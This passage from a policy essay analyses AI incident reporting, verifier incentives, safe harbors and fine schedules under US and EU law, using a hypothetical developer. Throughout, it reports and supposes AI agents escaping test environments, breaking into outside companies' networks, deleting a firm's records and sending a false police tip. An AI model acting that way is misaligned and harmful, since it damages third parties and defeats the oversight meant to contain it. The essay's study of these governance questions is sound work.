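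With that access, a verifier could notice a missing test, compare the effort behind different tests and find incidents in the company's logs. It would be much less likely to find a model the developer trained through an undisclosed subsidiary. It also couldn't examine a company that had never hired it, and smaller frontier developers wouldn't have to hire a verifier.

The verifier could refer a developer to prosecutors only for violating the bill's section on verification, for example by denying access. This power would not cover a failure to report a critical safety incident, because that duty is in another section. A verifier that discovered a concealed incident could still describe it in its assessment, which state attorneys general could opt in to receive. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary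 could consider an emergency order.

That duty gives a developer with a dangerous model a reason to obstruct the verifier. The fine for denying access could reach $1 million a day, or $45 million over 45 days. In the earlier example, a suspension of the same length cost a very large developer about $103 million in sales. The fine alone may not stop a developer from delaying the verifier, though delay is risky because the verifier must record any material limit on its access.

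Developers that are large but not very large would have only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. These developers could stop the auditor from taking notes or removing documents. Such restrictions protect secrets but also make it harder for the auditor to prove later what it saw.

### Who pays the verifier and who can sue it

Under the bill, the developer retains the verifier and presumably pays it too. Few companies are large enough to need a verifier, so losing one client could seriously hurt a verifier's business. The bill forbids the developer to make payment for the yearly audits depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. But it leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write.

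The standard a verifier applies also allows leniency. Under that standard, risk control is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that wanted to please its client could estimate the benefits optimistically without misstating any facts.

The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, so a business that lost $2 billion in property couldn't sue. The victim would also have to prove willful misconduct, not just carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence.

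The main risk to a verifier would then be losing its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate risk control, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer didn't make. This would give verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

Whether that reason is strong enough depends on what the verifier could lose. Suppose a verifier finds a serious flaw. The client is worth $20 million in future profit and has a 30% chance of leaving if the verifier reports the flaw, so reporting costs the verifier $6 million on average. If the verifier stays quiet, there is a 10% chance that the flaw emerges and the verifier loses a license worth $50 million, an expected loss of $5 million, so the verifier does better by staying quiet.

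If victims could also recover $30 million from a careless verifier, staying silent would cost the verifier an expected 0.1 × $80 million = $8 million, so it would report the flaw. But such liability might drive some verifiers out of the market, and the damages from a real catastrophe could far exceed any verifier's assets. The authority could get the same result without liability by choosing the verifier itself and paying it from a levy on developers. Reporting the flaw would then cost the verifier nothing, because the client could no longer leave.

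Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and AI companies, and a body that audits the auditors.

### Outside evaluators

An evaluator with access to a model can repeat a test and show that the developer's score was too low. But it can't easily learn about an incident on the developer's internal network or about a model the developer hasn't shown it.

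Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that outside evaluators are best placed to oversee models because they don't face the same conflicting incentives as employees. But evaluators depend on the developer for access. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a developer can suspend the account of a researcher who finds something inconvenient, and that the federal whistleblower proposals cover only people the company pays. SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation companies from retaliation either.

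Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant special access through individual contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A developer could therefore cite an outside evaluation as reassurance after limiting what the evaluators could examine. A law could require developers to explain why they withdraw access, and could allow the evaluator to send its unfinished findings to the authority.

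### Computing records

Training a frontier model takes so much computation that it is hard to hide from whoever supplies the chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations occupies 30,000 chips for about 96 days. The provider's bills and usage logs would record the rental even if the customer never registered as a developer.

Fennimore could split the work among five providers, using a different subsidiary for each. Each provider would see only a fifth of the threshold, so an authority would have to combine their records and find out who owned the subsidiaries. Even the combined total might not prove that Fennimore trained a frontier model, because it could have used the same chips to train several smaller models or run models that answer customers' questions.

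Computing records provide little evidence about testing. An evaluation may use a tiny fraction of the computation that training does, so the absence of a biology test wouldn't be noticeable on a bill. The records are also less independent when a developer owns its data centers or when its computing provider has invested in it.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require computing providers to report large training runs. The Act would apply to them only after an emergency order. A provider that knew about the order and helped the developer keep running a suspended model could owe up to $10 million a day.

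Computing records can still help auditors once a developer is in the regime. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see certain non-public information, including data on how a company allocates its computation. If the company's declared models account for only 60% of its computation, an auditor can ask what the rest was for.

### Injured third parties

Victims can expose an incident a developer has concealed, as Hugging Face might have done if OpenAI had stayed silent. Their evidence can also cast doubt on a low test score, because a model that has broken into a well-defended company has an ability the test may have missed.

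A victim may know about the damage without knowing which model caused it. The Philadelphia police received a false tip from an Anthropic model and apparently treated it as ordinary spam. An authority with access to victims' reports and developers' logs could match them, but only after somebody has noticed the harm. That would be far too late for a hazard such as help with a biological weapon.

### Raising detection without a discount

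Admati and colleagues prefer audits and compulsory monitoring to leniency programs because they raise the expected penalty for a breach, while a leniency program obtains information by lowering it. A legal requirement to monitor also stops a company from avoiding evidence by choosing not to monitor.

This argument applies less well to whistleblower rewards. Between 20% and 33% of the people in Beri and Baker's sample had taken part in the wrongdoing, so a reward can go to an offender. An authority could deny rewards to anyone who planned the breach, but it might then lose the witness who knows most about it.

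Audits also cost money, even for honest companies, which gives a developer near the threshold one more reason to train a smaller model and lawfully stay outside the regime.

Access also creates security risks, because a thief could bribe or hack any outsider who can examine a model's weights or its most dangerous test results. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having AI tools summarize information the auditors can't see directly. Both methods require the auditors to trust something they can't fully check.

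More tips also mean more false ones. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, and 47 whistleblowers received awards. Beri and Baker cite estimates that only 30 to 50 people sort the tips, or about 500 or more each. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance if officials seldom act on them. But if false tips often led to fines, companies would expect fines whether or not they complied. An AI office would have fewer companies to watch, but judging whether a test was too weak may take much longer than checking a suspicious trade.

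Scrutiny may also lead staff to write less down. An engineer who thinks a test was too short may say so in person rather than in a message that a verifier or prosecutor could later read, so colleagues elsewhere in the company may not hear the concern. Verifiers can uncover some unwritten concerns by interviewing staff, and a compulsory record of each test makes omissions easier to notice. But people tend to be more guarded on a compulsory form than in a message to a colleague.

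## Leniency and safe harbors designed for AI developers

Better detection gives a developer a reason to report an incident, but only if the law treats developers who report more leniently than those who don't. So far, the law offers AI developers little in return for reporting. Researchers have proposed more generous rules, many of them called *safe harbors*, which protect conduct that meets set conditions from specified sanctions or liability. The proposals differ in whether they protect against fines, lawsuits, suspension orders or publicity. They also differ in who qualifies, what deadlines and repairs they require, and what they exclude.

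### What the law already offers

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Bastians and Herbosch explain that reporting therefore doesn't in itself lead to a fine or liability. But the European Commission can act on the facts in the report. If Fennimore reports that its model entered a hospital network because nobody had checked the test environment, the Commission can ask why nobody checked, and fine the company if the omission breached the AI Act.

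Article 99 of the Act, which covers AI systems, goes slightly further by requiring an authority that sets a fine to consider how it learned of the breach, and in particular whether the company notified it. This is one factor among many, and the article specifies no discount for it. Suppose the fine would be €100 million and the chance of discovery is 40%. Ignoring collateral costs, reporting pays only if the discount is above 60%, and a company with a few days to decide cannot know whether the discount will be that large.

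Developers of general-purpose models have even less assurance that self-reporting will reduce their fines. The Commission fines them under Article 101, which requires it to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the company has made. Article 101 doesn't mention self-reporting, though the Commission could choose to reward it.

Article 57 offers the firmest protection, through *regulatory sandboxes*. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan. If the company keeps to the plan and follows official guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaching the Act. Because the company knows this before it starts, the protection may encourage it to seek oversight. The company remains liable for damage to other people, and the authority can suspend the tests if nobody can reduce a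 serious risk. The protection doesn't cover problems that the company finds in its ordinary work. It may also not cover a model's escape from a supervised test, since the escape may put the company outside the agreed plan.

US state laws mainly protect developers from publicity. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and publishes only a yearly summary. But the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that the state's emergency services office and the Attorney General may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies. Confidentiality may therefore help a developer keep some customers, but it doesn't keep the report from the Attorney General, who enforces the law.

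A developer that volunteers an incident may not even get confidentiality, because the exemption applies only to reports of critical safety incidents. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehavior by AI agents, concludes that nearly every incident it covers appears to fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident.

### Proposals to reward reporting

Bastians and Herbosch suggest two ways for the EU to encourage reports that the Act may not require. The stronger one is a safe harbor from sanctions, as in aviation. The softer one needs no new legislation. The AI Office would only have to publish guidance saying that it treats providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and that it will focus on monitoring them rather than sanctioning them. The Commission has already said something similar about companies that follow the Code.

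The word "all" in the guidance is a problem. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach but filed no report on RubyGems, so it might not have qualified. An honest company can also miss an incident. According to *Deviant Machines*, Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of its four break-ins. The guidance would work better if "all" meant every incident the company knew about or would have found with reasonable procedures.

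*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes shielding companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and transparently, unless they were willfully negligent or committed misconduct. Its table comparing 11 existing reporting systems, from drug safety to cybersecurity, suggests a problem for AI developers, because legal protection mostly goes to people who report voluntarily. A doctor who reports a bad reaction to a drug is shielded from civil lawsuits, but the table lists no such shield for the manufacturer, which has to report. Companies that must report data breaches in California get no protection either. The main exception is the US vaccine system, where the shield extends to manufacturers.

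An AI developer is more like the drug manufacturer than the doctor, since it made the product and may have caused the harm. The case for protecting the developer is strongest where it has no duty to report. Gailmard and colleagues recommend a narrow duty for the most severe events and voluntary reporting for the rest. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes a similar mix for India, with liability protection for good-faith reports and anonymity for whoever submits them.

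Many leniency rules also require companies to fix the problems they report. This can exclude the reports an authority most needs, those about dangers that nobody yet knows how to remove. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts where participants suggested safe harbors for disclosing a risk before a fix exists, since companies might otherwise suppress the information. A rule could require the developer to contain the danger, for example by taking the model offline, and allow more time for a lasting fix.

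### Deposits and anonymous reports

Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers joining a voluntary reporting scheme pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. If the deposit is $100 million and a developer that hides an incident has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected loss is $10 million, the same as under a $100 million fine. Because the scheme already holds the money, the developer can't avoid the loss by going bankrupt. But honest companies also have to tie up their capital. If borrowing costs 8% a year, the deposit costs each of them up to $8 million a year.

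A developer that intends to hide incidents would join a voluntary scheme only if it wanted something from the other members. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggested that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it. Other developers and outside experts would see potentially damaging reports with the company's name removed, but the government would see the name. They conceded that readers might guess the company from the tests it describes.

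For compulsory reporting, they proposed combining penalties for misreporting with protection from legal liability arising from taking part. When they wrote in 2024, the main US reporting rules came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. States have since made some reporting compulsory and adopted fines for false statements, but have not adopted the wider protection from liability or required deposits.

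California can't fully offer the exchange of information either. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't let officials share incident reports with other developers exposed to the same failure. Before the law passed, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that agencies might share anonymized findings with developers that could benefit from them.

### Protecting outside testers

Outsiders who look for problems also face legal risks. A researcher who tries to make a model misbehave may break the developer's terms of service, and an auditor whose findings hurt a company's share price may be sued for far more than the audit fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore decline to examine the riskiest systems.

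One proposed safe harbor would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts, under rules disclosed in advance. Testers would have to responsibly disclose what they find, refrain from taking or misusing sensitive data, and obey other laws. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could promise much of this in contracts now, without waiting for legislation.

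This safe harbor makes silence riskier for developers, because more outsiders can safely look for what a developer has hidden. It doesn't excuse developers from any penalties. Brundage and colleagues warn against a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm within the scope of an audit. The FRONTIER Act would already protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes. If another law also protected the developers they approve, some victims would have nobody to sue.

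### Certification in exchange for immunity

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting AI developers from some lawsuits if they accept outside oversight. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose to have one of these bodies certify and audit it every year, and in return nobody could sue it for harm that others caused by misusing its models. The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a certifier lost its license, every developer it had certified would lose protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

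Ball compares AI to the telephone network and electricity. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball argues that a developer can't reasonably answer for everything people do with a general form of intelligence. Ball also objects that lawsuits tend to target the richest company rather than the most culpable one, and that only about half of the money paid in US injury cases reaches the victims.

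Ball's shield has limits. Ball writes that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, the company "could and likely should" be liable. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 15 months later, and the shield would not have covered that break-in.

California's SB 813, a bill based on the same idea, began with a much broader shield. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The shield would also have covered businesses that used a certified system. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

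Ball's exclusion for recklessness answers part of this criticism, but other objections apply to both versions. Certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to lower their standards, and a certified developer has less reason to look for dangers the standards omit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee added that businesses using a certified system would be better off not examining it, because what they learned might be evidence of intent. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts can already consider whether a company complied with good standards, so immunity would matter mainly when the standards were bad.

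Business groups opposed the bill too, partly because its terms were vague. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the bill's reliance on voluntary cooperation but cautioned lawmakers about who would judge a company's good faith. The bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence.

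Certification can also discourage a developer from reporting problems. Suppose the liability shield saves Fennimore $50 million a year, and Fennimore discovers that a model no longer meets the standard. If it would lose the shield for six months by telling the certifier, reporting would cost it $25 million. A grace period for repairs would remove that cost, but the shield would still apply to claims from anyone injured during the period. A rebuttable presumption is safer because the developer has less to lose by reporting and an injured person can still win in court.

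Brundage and colleagues are cautious about such shields. They think the case for a shield is strongest when it covers deliberate misuse that a developer couldn't plausibly have prevented even with the best practices. They also think a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would make almost everyone worse off.

| Rule or proposal | Protects against | Who qualifies | By when | Required steps | Not protected |
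|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Treating a report as an admission | Developers that report under the Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None for this protection | The underlying breach |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Part of a fine, at the authority's discretion | Companies that notify a breach involving an AI system | No fixed date | None, but reducing harm counts in their favor | Anything beyond that discretion |
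| EU AI Act, Article 57 | Fines under the Act | Sandbox participants | Before testing | Follow the plan and guidance | Claims for damage |
| California SB 53 | Publicity | Developers that report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | None | Fines and lawsuits |
| Bastians and Herbosch, softer version | Most EU sanctions, in practice | Providers that report all incidents | Not specified | Not specified | Private lawsuits |
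| Gailmard and colleagues | Punitive enforcement | Transparent reporters | Promptly | Not specified | Willful negligence and misconduct |
| Kolt and colleagues | Liability arising from participation | Participating developers | Not specified | Not specified | Negligent or deliberate misreporting |
| Brundage and colleagues | Lawsuits and account suspensions | Outside testers and auditors | Rules disclosed before testing | Disclose findings responsibly | Misuse of data, other illegal conduct |
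| Ball | Lawsuits over misuse by others | Certified developers | Before the harm | Meet the certifier's standards | Loss of control, recklessness, deceit, gross negligence |

### The costs that forgiveness leaves in place

Nothing in the table protects a developer from an order to suspend a dangerous model, and nothing should, because an authority that learns of an imminent danger has to be able to stop it, whoever reported it. But the law can protect a developer that reports promptly from an order broader than the danger requires. If Fennimore has already disconnected the faulty model, the authority could let the company keep selling its other products.

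Lawsuits are harder to limit, because the official who receives a report usually can't promise that others won't sue. In California, the office that receives incident reports doesn't decide whether to sue, and under the FRONTIER Act both state prosecutors and the federal government could sue. A promise by one office would give developers little protection unless the legislature made it binding on the others.

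Forgiving the fine under SB 53 would do little to encourage developers to seek oversight, because the fine is a small part of what they fear. Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that the law, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, doesn't focus on making companies liable for harm. Larger claims would therefore be brought under other laws, such as those California used to sue OpenAI.

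### Whether a report should be evidence

Lawmakers could let developers report more freely by barring the use of their reports in court. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 does this for companies that report cyberattacks. Neither the report nor any document a company creates solely to prepare it can serve as evidence in a lawsuit. Government agencies generally can't base an enforcement action on information they obtained only from the report. The company's ordinary records, such as an engineer's message from the day of the attack, can still be used as evidence.

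This division would suit AI developers fairly well, but an AI law would need an exception for orders that prevent harm. The 2022 law is designed for companies that report attacks on themselves, whereas an AI developer may be reporting a danger to others. If officials couldn't act on information they had only from a report, they might be unable to suspend a dangerous model.

The rule would not have covered much of what California used against OpenAI, such as the company's statements to investigators and its published research. If the law protected only confidential filings, developers might put their findings there instead of in public papers, and other companies couldn't learn from them. Also protecting later publication of the same findings would reduce that problem.

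Injured people would bear some of the cost. Suppose Fennimore's agent destroys a freight company's records and causes a loss of $6 million. With Fennimore's report as evidence, the freight company has an 80% chance of winning, for an expected recovery of $4.8 million. Without the report, the chance falls to 50% and the expected recovery to $3 million. The rule therefore saves Fennimore $1.8 million at the freight company's expense, an amount that will seldom decide whether Fennimore reports. In a disaster with thousands of victims, the rule might well affect the developer's decision, but the victims would lose far more.

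Keeping a developer's disclosure secret can hurt a victim more than barring its use as evidence. The freight company may believe that its own software failed and so not sue anyone. A developer that wants leniency should therefore have to tell the people it has harmed. A legislature could still limit their claims to their actual losses, as US law can for cartel members who confess. Victims would get full compensation, and the developer would avoid punitive damages.

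### One incident under a complete rule

Suppose the incident happens on a Saturday, while Fennimore is testing the agent internally. The agent gets past its network limits, enters the freight company's systems and deletes the records. On Monday morning a Fennimore engineer reads the logs and realizes what happened. The engineer also finds that the team skipped a network check that Fennimore had promised in its published safety framework.

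The law gives Fennimore 72 hours to report an incident from the time its staff have good reason to suspect one. A short first report is enough, and the company has 30 days to complete it. It can correct honest mistakes without penalty, because early searches often miss things. It must also contain the agent immediately, tell the freight company, preserve the logs and agree on a date for the repair. The rule covers developers of any size, whether or not the incident meets the definition for compulsory reports.

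The ordinary fine for skipping the check is $40 million. The law reduces it as follows, and its promises bind every public prosecutor:

- **Prompt report.** Fennimore files on Tuesday. It pays $4 million, and the authority warns other developers that use the same test software.
- **Late report.** Fennimore's lawyers argue for three weeks before it files, but nobody else has come forward. It pays $20 million.
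- **No report.** Fennimore quietly repairs the test environment. If the authority finds out, the total fine is $120 million.
- **False report.** Fennimore files on Tuesday but knowingly states that the agent only visited a public website. If the authority finds out, the total fine is $240 million.

The freight company can claim its $6 million whenever it learns the truth. Fennimore also loses $20 million in delays and lost customers if it reports honestly, and $50 million if someone else exposes the incident. The chance of exposure is 40% if Fennimore says nothing but 30% if it files a false report, because officials stop looking once they have a plausible account.

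| What Fennimore does | Fine ($ million) | Other costs ($ million) | Chance of paying | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports promptly | 4 | 26 | 100% | 30 |
| Reports late | 20 | 26 | 100% | 46 |
| Doesn't report | 120 | 56 | 40% | 70.4 |
| Reports falsely | 240 | 56 | 30% | 88.8 |

The false report carries the largest fine because it does more damage than silence and is harder to discover. If both carried a fine of $120 million, the expected cost of a false report would be only $52.8 million, and Fennimore would do better to lie than to say nothing.

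The fine for a late report has to stay well below the fine for silence. If the law treated a report on the fourth day as no report at all, Fennimore would owe $120 million plus $26 million in other costs. Silence would cost it $70.4 million on average, so it would never report after missing the deadline. An even better rule would raise the fine for a late report a little with each day of delay.

If the freight company or an employee reports to the authority before Fennimore does, Fennimore loses the discount. But if it still files an honest report within 72 hours, it meets its reporting duty and owes only the ordinary $40 million. Its total cost is then $66 million, slightly less than the average cost it faced from staying silent before anyone came forward.

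Fining prompt reporters less than silent developers isn't enough to encourage reporting if detection is weak. With a 10% chance of exposure, silence costs Fennimore $17.6 million on average, while a prompt report costs $26 million even if the authority forgives the entire fine. With the fine included, a prompt report costs $30 million, so the fine for silence would have to exceed $244 million to make reporting cheaper.

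Fennimore still has a reason to run the check, because an incident costs it $30 million even if it reports promptly. If skipping the check saves $100,000 but raises the chance of an incident by one percentage point, the added risk costs Fennimore $300,000 on average, which is more than it saves.

### Repeated and reckless breaches

Suppose Fennimore promises to repair its test environment by June, fails to, and has a second escape in August. The heavier penalty most people would want could discourage Fennimore from reporting it. If the law doubled the ordinary fine to $80 million and withdrew the discount, a prompt report would cost Fennimore $106 million, including its other costs. If the fine for silence stayed at $120 million, Fennimore would hide the second incident.

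The extra penalty should fall mainly on concealment. The law could raise the charge for a prompt report from $4 million to $12 million and double the fines for silence and false reports. A developer would then lose $38 million for a prompt report, $118.4 million for silence and $160.8 million for a false report.

A law also has to define a repeat incident carefully, because a developer with good monitoring finds more incidents than one that rarely looks. Counting reports would punish the developer with better monitoring. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and a limit of one or two forgiven incidents would give a company with that record no reason to report the rest. The heavier scale should apply only when an incident has the same cause as an earlier one and the developer has missed the agreed deadline for fixing it.

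A reckless company should get no discount on the fine for the breach itself. If Fennimore's managers had read three warnings that agents could escape and had continued the test anyway, the law could fine the company $80 million for the breach even after a prompt report. But a reckless company that reports should still pay less than one that hides. If the fine for silence is $240 million, reporting costs Fennimore $106 million and silence costs it $118.4 million. If the law instead fined reckless companies $240 million whether or not they reported, they would stop reporting the worst-run tests.

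The boundary also has to be clear enough for a company to apply within 72 hours. A court can take years to settle a term such as "gross negligence", and a cautious lawyer may advise silence if the discount depends on the outcome. The law could instead base the choice of scale on a few facts that a company can quickly check in its own records, such as whether a manager received a written warning or whether anyone disabled a safeguard to save time.
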